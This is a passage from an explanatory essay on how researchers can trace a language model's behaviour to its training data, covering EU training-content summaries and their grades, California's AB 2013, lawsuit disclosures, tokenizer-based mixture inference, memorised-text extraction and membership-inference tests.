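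Filings increased sharply as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reported on 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries and evaluated 38. It thought another 20 models needed summaries. Most of the summaries it evaluated got a C for transparency, meaning how clear and complete they are, and between C- and D for usefulness, meaning whether people can act on them.

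Two omissions matter most for explaining model behaviour. Most providers named Common Crawl without saying which snapshots they had used, so researchers could not search the pages those providers started from. The Lab also found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. It pointed out that Anthropic's summary named no scraped sites, although Reddit had sued the company in 2025 for allegedly scraping Reddit users' comments.

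It was sometimes unclear which model a summary covered. OpenAI had filed a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lab conceded that Sol might not need its own if OpenAI had built it from Luna, but outsiders had no way to know whether it had.

By the time of the Lab's later count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, it had found 80 summaries and thought 46 were missing. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had filed by then, whereas in August MiniMax had been the only Chinese provider. Here are some of the later grades:

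| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

These grades come from the Lab's own method, which it designed largely for people exercising their legal rights. Providers gain or lose marks for details such as the date format and whether readers can find the document. The overall grade can therefore be higher than the scores for the parts needed to study a model's behaviour. In the Lab's detailed evaluation of GPT-5.5's summary, OpenAI scored 47.5 per cent for usefulness overall, but 7.7 per cent on public datasets and 24.1 per cent on crawled data.

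The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. These companies had not published a summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies and had not named the companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

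This may increase the number of summaries without improving their quality. The Commission can ask a company to correct a poorly completed template, but it has said it will not check whether the company used particular works.

### The summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in September 2026. The table below compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July.

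| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Named public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Licensed data | Neither yes nor no: partnerships that may include access to archives | Yes, text and images |
| Other private data | Yes, unnamed | Yes, unnamed |
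| Crawler and dates | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Main domains crawled | Categories, such as technical repositories, government resources and community sites | Categories, such as technical documentation and mathematics sites, plus ".com, .org, and .net" |
| User data | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Chats and coding sessions, where users allow it or send feedback |
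| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed others | Kinds of model only, some of them Anthropic's own unreleased models |
| Other sources | Material from OpenAI, its vendors and professionals | "Acquired physical texts" |

Suppose the researcher finds that Astra repeats the claim about tax, and puts her four questions about origin to OpenAI's summary.

OpenAI has disclosed some of the sources in Astra's corpus, but not their shares. It crawled "community and general-interest sites", so outsiders cannot rule out forums, but they don't know which sites it crawled or how much each contributed. OpenAI gave Common Crawl's share for GPT-3, but for Astra it has disclosed only that it used Common Crawl.

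OpenAI says its crawling period began in about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded in December 2015. The company may have counted pages that someone else had saved earlier. Without an explanation, the date is a poor guide to what GPTBot collected.

*Did the corpus contain this document or benchmark, and how many times?* The summary doesn't answer this for the retracted newspaper article, but it offers a clue. OpenAI designed GPTBot to obey robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may collect from a website. OpenAI also takes steps to apply those instructions to sites in public web datasets. If the newspaper had blocked GPTBot, that would be some evidence that the corpus didn't include the original page. It wouldn't be evidence about the copies on hundreds of other sites, which may not have blocked any crawlers.

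She could also look for the article in Common Crawl. If she found it, she would know that it had been available to OpenAI, but not whether it had remained in the training data after filtering and sampling. The template has no field for benchmarks, so she would not learn from it whether Astra had been trained on the tests she planned to use.

The summary for Astra names no documents, so it cannot show which ones contributed to this behaviour. According to its field on synthetic data, OpenAI trained Astra partly on text from GPT-5.5, so a researcher could ask GPT-5.5 the same questions if it were still available. If GPT-5.5 made the same claim, Astra might have learned it from GPT-5.5's text, but both models might equally have learned it from the same web pages. The AI Accountability Lab found that OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) also names Common Crawl as the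 only large public dataset.

No description of training content could show what a model would do if particular documents had been absent from its training data. Somebody would have to train a comparable model without those documents, and a general description doesn't give enough information to build one.

Anthropic's summary would leave her in much the same position. It gives less detail about synthetic data, since Anthropic doesn't name the models that generated it, and more about one source, the physical texts.

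### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, also called the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used, covering 12 subjects:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate
4. the types of data points
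5. whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they contain personal information
8. whether they contain aggregate information about consumers
9. how the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
10. when the data was collected
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

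The law covers systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022, with exceptions such as national defence. Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) points out that it also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model. That could help someone studying an adapted model whose origins are uncertain. The law sets no penalty, but the firm's lawyers think the state might enforce it through its unfair-competition law.

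Some of these subjects go further than the EU template. The researcher could learn from the date of first use that a dataset arrived too late to explain a behaviour in an older model. A full answer about cleaning, which is also on the list, could reveal a filter that removed the community's newspapers. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so a developer can mention every subject without naming a dataset or describing a filter.

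According to Orr, OpenAI's statement lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labelled data and user data. This is close to the sentence in the GPT-5 card. Orr adds that copyright holders can't learn from the statement whether OpenAI used their work, and he calls early compliance across the industry "broad and vague at best". xAI sued to overturn the law and is appealing its initial loss. Other companies' statements so far suggest that complying with the law need not reveal much.

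### What lawsuits have revealed

Court cases have revealed more specific facts about closed models than the cards have, as *Kadrey v. Meta* did for Llama. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over its use of books. According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from Books3, LibGen and a third collection. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It assembled different sets of books from the resulting library to train different models. Alsup held that the training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

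The ruling makes Anthropic's later summary easier to interpret. Readers who know about the scanning will suspect that "acquired physical texts" refers to a very large collection of books, though the phrase alone doesn't indicate the scale. They will also take seriously the possibility that Claude learned a phrase or an argument from a printed source that was never on the web. The summary doesn't confirm that Opus 5 was trained on the same scans.

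A developer that deletes training data can lose the ability to answer questions about it. Letters unsealed in 2024, in a case brought by authors, revealed that OpenAI stopped using Books1 and Books2 in late 2021 and then deleted them. The two collections made up 16 per cent of GPT-3's training, and the authors' lawyers believed they held more than 100,000 published books. Unless another copy survives, even OpenAI can't search them for the source of something GPT-3 wrote.

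The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers search training data on secured computers. They could look for individual articles, which is the kind of search the researcher wants to make. But they worked under confidentiality rules, and they were looking for copies of the newspaper's articles, so their search might never turn up an anonymous post about immigrants and tax.

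Lawsuits therefore give a lopsided view of a corpus. They reveal most about books and journalism, whose owners have a reason to sue and the money to do it. Reddit's suit against Anthropic, which concerns user comments, is a partial exception, but the people who write such comments seldom sue. If a model learned the false claim from scattered remarks on small forums, a lawsuit is unlikely to reveal them.

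### Can summaries for rights holders help explain behaviour?

The European summaries are mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, but the Commission's notice says it also expects transparency to help academics evaluate a model's limitations and the harms associated with its data. The Commission also expects companies that build on a model to use the summary to judge how diverse the data is. Blankvoort and colleagues similarly argue that researchers, like copyright holders, need to see what developers feed to their models.

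A properly completed summary would help them somewhat. The researcher could compare the domain lists of a model that makes the claim about tax and one that doesn't. If the developer named the models behind its synthetic data and linked to their summaries, as the template asks, she could trace the chain of training from one model to the next. OpenAI and Anthropic filed poor summaries, but they left out information the template asks for, so their filings don't show that the template is inadequate on these points.

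The domain lists might reveal less than the researcher hopes. Open Future suspects that all the major developers pretrain on roughly the same data, every public page they can get, and that their lists would be nearly identical. This is a guess, since nobody has published the lists. If it is right, the researcher could look for the cause of the difference in filtering, in how often each source was repeated, in private data or in later training. But she could learn little about these, because the template lets developers describe most of them only in general terms.

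The more serious objection is that rights holders and researchers need different facts. A novelist wants to know whether a developer used her book at all. A researcher explaining a model's behaviour needs to know how much text of a certain kind the model was trained on, how often that text was repeated and what other text contradicted it. If two developers crawled the same domains, but one trained seven times on the encyclopaedias and the other seven times on the message boards, their summaries could be identical. Open Future proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, which would have distinguished the two developers, and in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* it criticised the Commission for settling on broad ranges. But the AI Act's explanation of the summary calls for it to be comprehensive in scope "instead of technically detailed".

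The template could help the researcher decide where to look, but even with a perfect summary, she usually could not show that a source caused the behaviour.

Orr doubts that more detail would be enough even for accountability. He argues that knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why the developer included it or how anyone could contest that decision. Documentation written afterwards also tends to make improvised choices look orderly. This objection seems right if the aim is to hold a company responsible, but it matters less for explaining a model's behaviour, because a page has the same effect on training whether the developer chose it carefully or included it by accident.

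Orr gives the example of the crawlers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. Outsiders don't know how these crawlers find pages or decide which to collect first. Orr cites research showing that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions, so a crawler could skip the immigrant community's own pages before any filter could remove them. Neither the EU template nor AB 2013 requires developers to publish their crawlers' rules.

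## Inferring the contents of a corpus from the model

Developers who withhold their pretraining data still release things they made from it. These include the weights of open-weight models, and tokenizers, which some closed developers publish so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. Outsiders can also ask either kind of model to continue a text. The weights, the tokenizer and the continuations all depend on text the developer chose, so outsiders can sometimes use them to infer what the corpus contains. The results mostly help answer the first question about origin, which is what sources went into the corpus and in what shares.

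### Estimating shares from the tokenizer

Most developers build their tokenizers by byte-pair encoding. A program splits a large sample of text into words and the words into bytes (in English, one byte is one letter). It counts every pair of neighbouring pieces and joins the most frequent pair into a new piece wherever it occurs. It repeats the count and the merge until it has as many tokens as the developer wanted, which can be 200,000. The released file lists the merges in order because the tokenizer has to apply them in that order to any new text.

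A tokenizer's merge list ranks pairs of tokens by their frequency in the sample it was trained on. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, the 52nd merge joined a semicolon to a line break, which must have been the most common pair left after the first 51 merges. Lines end in semicolons much more often in code than in prose, so the sample probably contained a lot of code.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used a tokenizer's ordered list of merges to estimate the share of each kind of text in its training data. They collected samples of each kind of text the developer might have used, applied the merges to them one at a time, and counted the token pairs at every step. When those counts are weighted by the correct shares, the pair that the tokenizer merged at each step should have the highest total. Comparing that pair with any other therefore gives a linear constraint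 on the shares.

Suppose a developer used only English and Spanish, and the tokenizer's first three merges are t+h, d+e and th+e. These are invented counts from equal-sized samples of the two languages:

| Pair | English sample | Spanish sample |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 50 | 0 |
| d + e | 10 | 60 |
| th + e (possible only after the first merge) | 30 | 0 |
| l + a | 10 | 40 |

Call the English share x, so that the Spanish share is 1 − x.

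1. The program merged t+h first, so it was at least as common as d+e. That means 50x ≥ 10x + 60(1 − x), and x is at least 0.6.
2. It then merged d+e, although th+e was now available. That means 10x + 60(1 − x) ≥ 30x, and x is at most 0.75.
3. It merged th+e next, ahead of l+a. That means 30x ≥ 10x + 40(1 − x), and x is at least 0.67.

Three merges put the English share between 67 and 75 per cent. Hayase and colleagues used up to 30,000 merges, with a huge number of rival pairs at each step, so the range is very narrow. Their samples never match the developer's text exactly, and some of the constraints conflict. They therefore allowed constraints to be violated and used a solver to find the shares with the smallest total violation.

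They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. For five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with about 20 points for random guessing. For a mixture of code and four kinds of English text, it was about 1.3 points. English books and English web pages use much the same letter pairs, so they are harder to tell apart than English and Spanish.

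Here are some of their estimates for real tokenizers. The remainder in each case is academic text and Wikipedia.

| Tokenizer | English web pages | English books | Code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 83.6% | 15.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.3% | 6.8% | 62.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 20.7% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 39.0% |
| Llama 1 | 11.3% | 23.1% | 19.2% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3 (new merges only) | 12.7% | 8.5% | 30.2% | 48.5% |
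| Claude 1 and 2 | 12.7% | 17.4% | 57.5% | 3.7% |

The GPT-2 figures match OpenAI's disclosure that it used English web pages linked from Reddit, except that they also show books, which OpenAI hadn't deliberately included. Hayase and colleagues learned more from the GPT-4o figures, which showed 68 languages that each made up at least 0.1 per cent of the sample.

If the immigrant community in the tax example writes mostly in its own language, the researcher could check whether that language made up a measurable share of the corpus. If it made up almost none, the model probably learned about the community mainly from what other people wrote.

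### When the tokenizer's text is not the model's

That last step assumes that the developer trained the tokenizer and the model on the same mix of text, which may not be true. Llama 1 is a good test because Meta published the model's mixture. It was 4.5 per cent books and 82 per cent web pages, while the estimates from the tokenizer are 23.1 per cent books and 11.3 per cent web pages. The estimated share of other languages is also far too high, since Wikipedia, the only source Meta listed as multilingual, made up just 4.5 per cent of training.

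Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta built the tokenizer from a different sample with many more books, which have a more standard vocabulary than web pages. Their estimate could also be wrong. Llama's tokenizer starts from characters instead of bytes, and in their tests on ten languages this raised the typical error to about 0.9 points. Counting pairs in Wikipedia when the tokenizer came from web pages raised it to about 1.7 points. Both errors are far smaller than the 70-point gap in the web share, but the tests were on languages, and counting pairs in the wrong kind of text might cause larger errors when distinguishing books from web pages. It still seems more likely that Meta used a different sample.

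A tokenizer built mostly from English text cuts other languages into many small pieces, which makes them slow and expensive to process, so a developer may give those languages extra weight in the tokenizer's training data. Meta's published mix for Muse Glimmer's tokenizer contains exactly as much multilingual text as code, which looks like a deliberate balance of this kind.

A model's tokenizer can also come from an earlier model or another developer. Llama 2 reused Llama 1's, and GPT-4 reused GPT-3.5's. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer are copied from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer, and Meta added 27,744 of its own, so most of the tokenizer is evidence about OpenAI's data.

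The same assumption matters for a second use of tokenizers, testing whether a developer used a particular dataset. Some tokens are so odd that they point to a source. OpenAI's tokenizers include "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's name, which can only have become a token because it occurred very often in the sample. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), Tong, Du and colleagues built a test from such cases. They trained many tokenizers, half with the dataset and half without it. They then discarded the tokens found in both groups and checked which group's remaining tokens overlapped more with the vocabulary of the developer's tokenizer.

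On a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens, this test had an AUC of 0.771. Given one dataset that was in the sample and one that wasn't, it would score the right one higher about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A version that takes less compute, because it needs only one extra tokenizer, reached 0.740. Comparing the order of the merges, which works well for estimating shares, was not much use here, because adding one dataset barely changes the order of the common tokens. Datasets were easier to detect when they were larger or when the tokenizer had a larger vocabulary.

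The researcher might use this test to check for a whole forum with its own slang and usernames. The test is unlikely to detect a single newspaper article in ordinary English, because the article probably would not create a token of its own. Even a clear result for the forum would be evidence only about the text used to train the tokenizer. Tong and colleagues list Llama's tokenizer as trained on Llama's pretraining data, but the estimates above make this doubtful.

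### Rare tokens in gpt-oss

A string that was common in the tokenizer's sample but rare in the model's training text gets a token that the model is hardly ever trained on. These glitch tokens can make a model behave strangely. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". Outsiders can use glitch tokens to learn about the model's training text.

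The embedding table, the relevant part of the weights, holds a list of numbers for each token. Training adjusts a token's numbers when the token occurs, so the table holds traces of how training treated each token. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's weights, but in August 2025 it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, with 21 and 117 billion parameters. Their tokenizer extends the one OpenAI used for GPT-4o.

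OpenAI disclosed very little about the training data for its gpt-oss models. The model card, *gpt-oss*, describes a text-only dataset of "trillions of tokens" focused on science, coding and general knowledge, with a cut-off of June 2024 and a filter to remove hazardous material, especially about biological weapons. The announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss*, adds that the text was mostly English.

A forum post, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, measured the size of each token's embedding. About 936 were tiny, probably because those tokens never occurred in training and weight decay, a routine part of the process, shrank their embeddings towards zero. They are reserved tokens and a few stray bytes, so they reveal little about sources. Some of the largest embeddings belonged to English words such as "accordingly" and "code", which might mean that OpenAI finished training with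 reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The non-English tokens with large embeddings included phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites.

The post then describes a test of whether models knew these phrases. Several models were asked, four times each, to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens and name the language. GPT-5 was right all four times on more than a third of the tokens and wrong all four times on about as many. Claude 4, which uses a different tokenizer, always answered correctly, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate. A model receives each token as an arbitrary number rather than as written characters, so if it can translate a token, that token almost certainly appeared in its training data. The conclusion that GPT-5's training text contained some phrases from such sites seems sound.

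OpenAI's models may have learned the pornographic phrases from moderation blocklists on GitHub rather than from the sites themselves. The models did better on phrases that appeared more often on GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.448), where people post both spam and lists of phrases for moderators to block. But the correlation is only moderate, and a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too, so the source remains uncertain.

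Embedding size alone is a poor test of a token's rarity, because the author couldn't explain why rare tokens had large embeddings when weight decay should have shrunk them. A model's wrong answer about a phrase is also weak evidence that the phrase was missing from the training data, since the tokenizer may split it differently inside a longer string. OpenAI had built most of the gpt-oss tokenizer for earlier models, so its Chinese tokens don't contradict the company's description of the gpt-oss training data as mostly English.

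The method works only for strings that are single tokens. The community's name might be one, and if so the researcher could check whether the model had learned it. She couldn't use the method to look for a sentence about tax.

### Passages the model has memorised

Models sometimes reproduce longer passages from their training data. Getting a model to reproduce a training text is called extraction, and researchers measure it as the probability that the model, given the opening of a passage, will produce the rest exactly. They calculate this by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each correct token in turn. If the continuation is three tokens long and those probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the model will produce all three with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684, or about two times in three.

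The usual test gives the model a 50-token opening and checks whether it produces the 50-token continuation. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.9 would reproduce the whole continuation only 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 50). Anyone with the weights can calculate this probability in a single pass over the text, without sampling repeatedly until the passage appears.

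Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, counted a passage as extracted if the model's probability of generating it was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. As a check, they tested Llama models on novels published in 2025, after Meta had trained the models. When they used longer prompts from one of these novels, no passage reached a trillionth of that threshold, excluding the copyright notice and well-known quotations, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a successful extraction.

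The researchers applied the test to 200 books from Books3, using 14 open-weight models and starting a new passage every ten characters. They chose half the books at random and picked the other half themselves, including popular novels and works by the authors who sued Meta. They calculated coverage, the share of a book's characters that fell inside at least one extracted continuation. The table gives coverage at two stricter thresholds for the first Harry Potter novel and Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. All three models in the table had Books3 in their training data.

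| Model | Harry Potter, at least 1% | Harry Potter, at least 50% | Sandman Slim, at least 1% | Sandman Slim, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised practically all of Orwell's *1984*, and when Cooper and colleagues gave it the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. Other models of similar size had memorised much less. At the 0.1 per cent threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9 per cent for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model.

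The spread across books is just as wide. Most of the 200 had coverage below 2 per cent, even for Llama 3.1 70B. Across Books3 as a whole, about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages can be extracted from that model. Developers often quote averages like this, but a model can have an average this low and still contain a complete copy of *1984*.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google have not said whether they used Books3, but the study found that Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek's model and Gemma 2 could all reproduce distinctive passages from some of the books in that dataset. Cooper and colleagues conclude that all three models were trained on at least parts of those books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that extraction from closed models is also possible, though it doesn't always succeed.

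A recovered passage doesn't show which copy the model was trained on. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet it could complete a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were quotations that appear widely on the web, including verses from the King James Bible and lines from a speech by Barack Obama. Similarly, the seven largest models in the study had memorised the same two famous passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. If the researcher could extract the retracted newspaper article, she would know that the training text included it in some form, but not which of the hundreds of sites it came from.

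### Why a failed extraction does not show absence

The clearest example is *Sandman Slim*, which was in the training data of all three models in the table, though they reproduce almost none of it. Models don't memorise most of their training data, so an outsider who ran the same test on a model with undisclosed data and found nothing would learn very little about whether the book was in it.

An extraction test can miss text that a model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. Longer prompts don't always help, though. The same model had mostly memorised *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but some long passages could not be extracted however much of the preceding text it was given.

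Requiring an exact match can also miss a good deal of memorized text, since a model fails if it gets one comma wrong in an otherwise perfect page. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured the chance of producing any continuation within a few edits of the original. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produced the exact text 14.3 per cent of the time. Counting two close variants as well raised the figure to 35.8 per cent.

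A 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it by at most two tokens, too many to check individually. Estimating a low probability reliably by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The 2026 method instead builds the continuation one token at a time, keeps the 20 or so most likely versions at each step, and adds up the probabilities of the finished versions that are close enough to the passage. The result is a minimum, because the method can miss some variants but never overcounts. It takes about as much computation as 20 samples.

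For some passages the estimate rose from zero for an exact match to more than 85 per cent for a close one. The overall rates stayed low. For Olmo 2 32B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, the share of Wikipedia passages counted as extracted rose from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent. Olmo 2 is fully open, so outsiders know its corpus includes Wikipedia, but the better test still missed more than 97 per cent of the passages.

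### Why recovered passages say little about shares

Passages recovered from a model are a sample of what it memorised, which depends heavily on how often a text was repeated and on the size of the model. So even if half of the passages came from books, books may not have made up half the corpus. Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim* each appear in Books3 as one title among nearly 200,000, but a researcher who judged by the passages recovered from Llama 3.1 70B would conclude that Meta had trained only on Harry Potter.

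Comparisons between models have the same problem. Within each size class, newer Llama models have usually memorised more of a given book than older ones. Meta may have repeated its books more often during training or added further copies when it downloaded LibGen, or the web pages in the later corpora may have quoted the books more. The larger training runs could also have increased memorisation. Any of these could explain the increase, but only some would mean that books made up a larger share of the corpus.

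A more basic limit on extraction is that the outsider must already have the text. Cooper and colleagues could test 200 books because they had a copy of Books3, and the researcher can test the newspaper article because she has read it. If the model picked up the claim about tax from remarks on small forums, each worded differently and posted once, she wouldn't know what to test for. Text that occurs only once is also the least likely to be extracted.

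## Testing whether a document or benchmark was in the training data

Extraction usually misses text that a model has not memorised, which includes most newspaper articles. Training on an article may still have left a fainter trace by making its words slightly more probable. Membership inference is a statistical test for such traces. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, defined the basic problem as deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data by querying the model. They were concerned with privacy, and one of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where merely being listed reveals something about a patient. For language models, the same kind of test could answer the second question about origin, whether the corpus contained a given document.

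### Scoring a text

The tester runs the text through the model and records p(t), the probability the model gives to each correct token given the tokens before it. The main scores combine these probabilities in different ways. In the table, T is the number of tokens, log is the natural logarithm, and q(t) is the probability a reference model gives to the same token. The reference model is a similar model that was not trained on the text.

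| Score | Formula | Sign of membership |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | −(1/T) × sum of log p(t) over all tokens | Low |
| Min-K% | Average of log p(t) over the K per cent of tokens with the lowest p(t) | High (near zero) |
| Reference ratio | (1/T) × sum of [log p(t) − log q(t)] over all tokens | High |

Suppose a sentence has five tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.6. The loss is 1.09. Min-20% uses only the least likely fifth of the tokens, here the fourth token, so the score is log 0.02, or −3.91. If a reference model gave the fourth token a probability of 0.01 and the other tokens the same probabilities as the first model, the ratio would be (log 0.02 − log 0.01)/5, or 0.14.

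The loss is a poor score because it mostly measures how predictable a text is. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may predict an unseen text well because the text contains common phrases and familiar structures. A routine press release would get a low loss whether or not the developer had trained on it. Min-K% is meant to avoid this problem by ignoring the easy tokens, on the theory that an unseen text will usually contain a few words to which the model gives a very low probability. The reference ratio deals with the problem more directly, because an easy text is easy for both models, so its predictability cancels out.

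To turn a score into a test, the tester picks a threshold and flags every text beyond it. The true-positive rate is the share of members (texts that were in the training data) that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. The AUC, which Tong and colleagues used for their tokenizer test, summarizes performance across all thresholds (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A test can therefore have a respectable AUC and still flag hardly any members at a threshold strict enough to support an accusation.

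All of these scores need token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, use only the text a model generates. They give the model the opening of a document, sample many continuations and measure how much these overlap with the real ending. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, sample one word at a time instead, so that an early mismatch doesn't affect later words, and give partial credit for words with a similar meaning.

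### Why many reported successes were spurious

To check whether such a test works, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). For models with undisclosed data, many have used dates to separate the two. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its non-members from articles written after 2023. A model trained between those years can't have learned from the later articles and very probably learned from the earlier ones.

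However, the two groups also differ in topic. Anyone can tell without a model that an article about a balloon over North America in February 2023 is a late one. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested this with simple classifiers that had no access to the language model. They reliably separated members from non-members, and on several published benchmarks they beat the best reported membership tests. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore not evidence that a test detects training.

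Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and keep WikiMIA because few other benchmarks work for closed models. They also built a harder version, which compares an article's text at the end of 2016 with its text from 2024 or later. That removes most of the difference in subject, though the newer text may still mention newer events. Yi and Li's benchmark for current closed models returns to the original design, with events from 2015 and 2016 as members and events from 2025 as non-members. Readers therefore can't tell from its results for models such as GPT-5 how much of the success comes from dates.

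The researcher would have the same problem with the retracted newspaper article. If she compared its loss with the losses of articles published after the model's cut-off date, its loss might be lower simply because the training data contained more about the politicians and events of its time.

### Can a membership test prove anything?

Better-matched comparisons would help, but Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even these cannot establish that a developer trained on a particular text. In their example, a newspaper trying to convince a judge must show that the model's score on its article would be very unlikely if the developer had left the article out. Testing that would require training models by the same process on the same data without the article. Outsiders don't know the rest of the data or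 the exact process, and training even one such model would cost too much, so they can't measure the test's false-positive rate for that article.

Testers instead keep the one model they have and count how often the test wrongly flags other texts that were not in the training data. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of how this can fail. Suppose training without the article would, by chance, produce a model with a low loss on it half the time, while every other unseen text gets a high loss. The tester would measure a false-positive rate of zero, but the true rate for this article would be 50 per cent.

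One idea for a fairer comparison is to use texts published just before and just after the model's cut-off date. This reduces the difference in dates, but it can't test an old article, and the developer may have collected the source of the texts long before the cut-off. Another idea is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues reply with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained without a single line of the books would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites.

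The drafts argument matters a good deal for the retracted article because hundreds of sites copied it and others presumably discussed it, and a high score might come from any of these copies or discussions. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already found that membership tests often flag texts or images that merely resemble a training example. Using a test with this weakness, the researcher might correctly conclude that the model had learned from something like the article, which may be enough to explain the claim about tax, but she could not identify the document.

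Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. The first is a canary, such as a random nine-digit number that a publisher hides in the code of each article's page before putting it online. The publisher later ranks that number against all the others it could have picked, by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model never learned from the page, the real number has no more than a k in N chance of ranking in the top k of N possibilities. A test that requires a rank in the top 1 per cent therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 1 per cent, which can be worked out without training another model. The second is a watermark, where a publisher uses a secret random key to favour some words over others in its text and then looks for traces of that pattern in the model's output. The third is a long, distinctive passage extracted from the model, and it is the only kind that works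 for text nobody prepared in advance.

The argument seems right about proof, but someone trying to explain a model's behaviour doesn't have to convince a judge. She could make good use of a test that was right four times out of five. However, she can't find out how often the test is right for a model whose training data she doesn't have, whereas this can be checked for a model with public data.

### The OLMo 2 twin experiment

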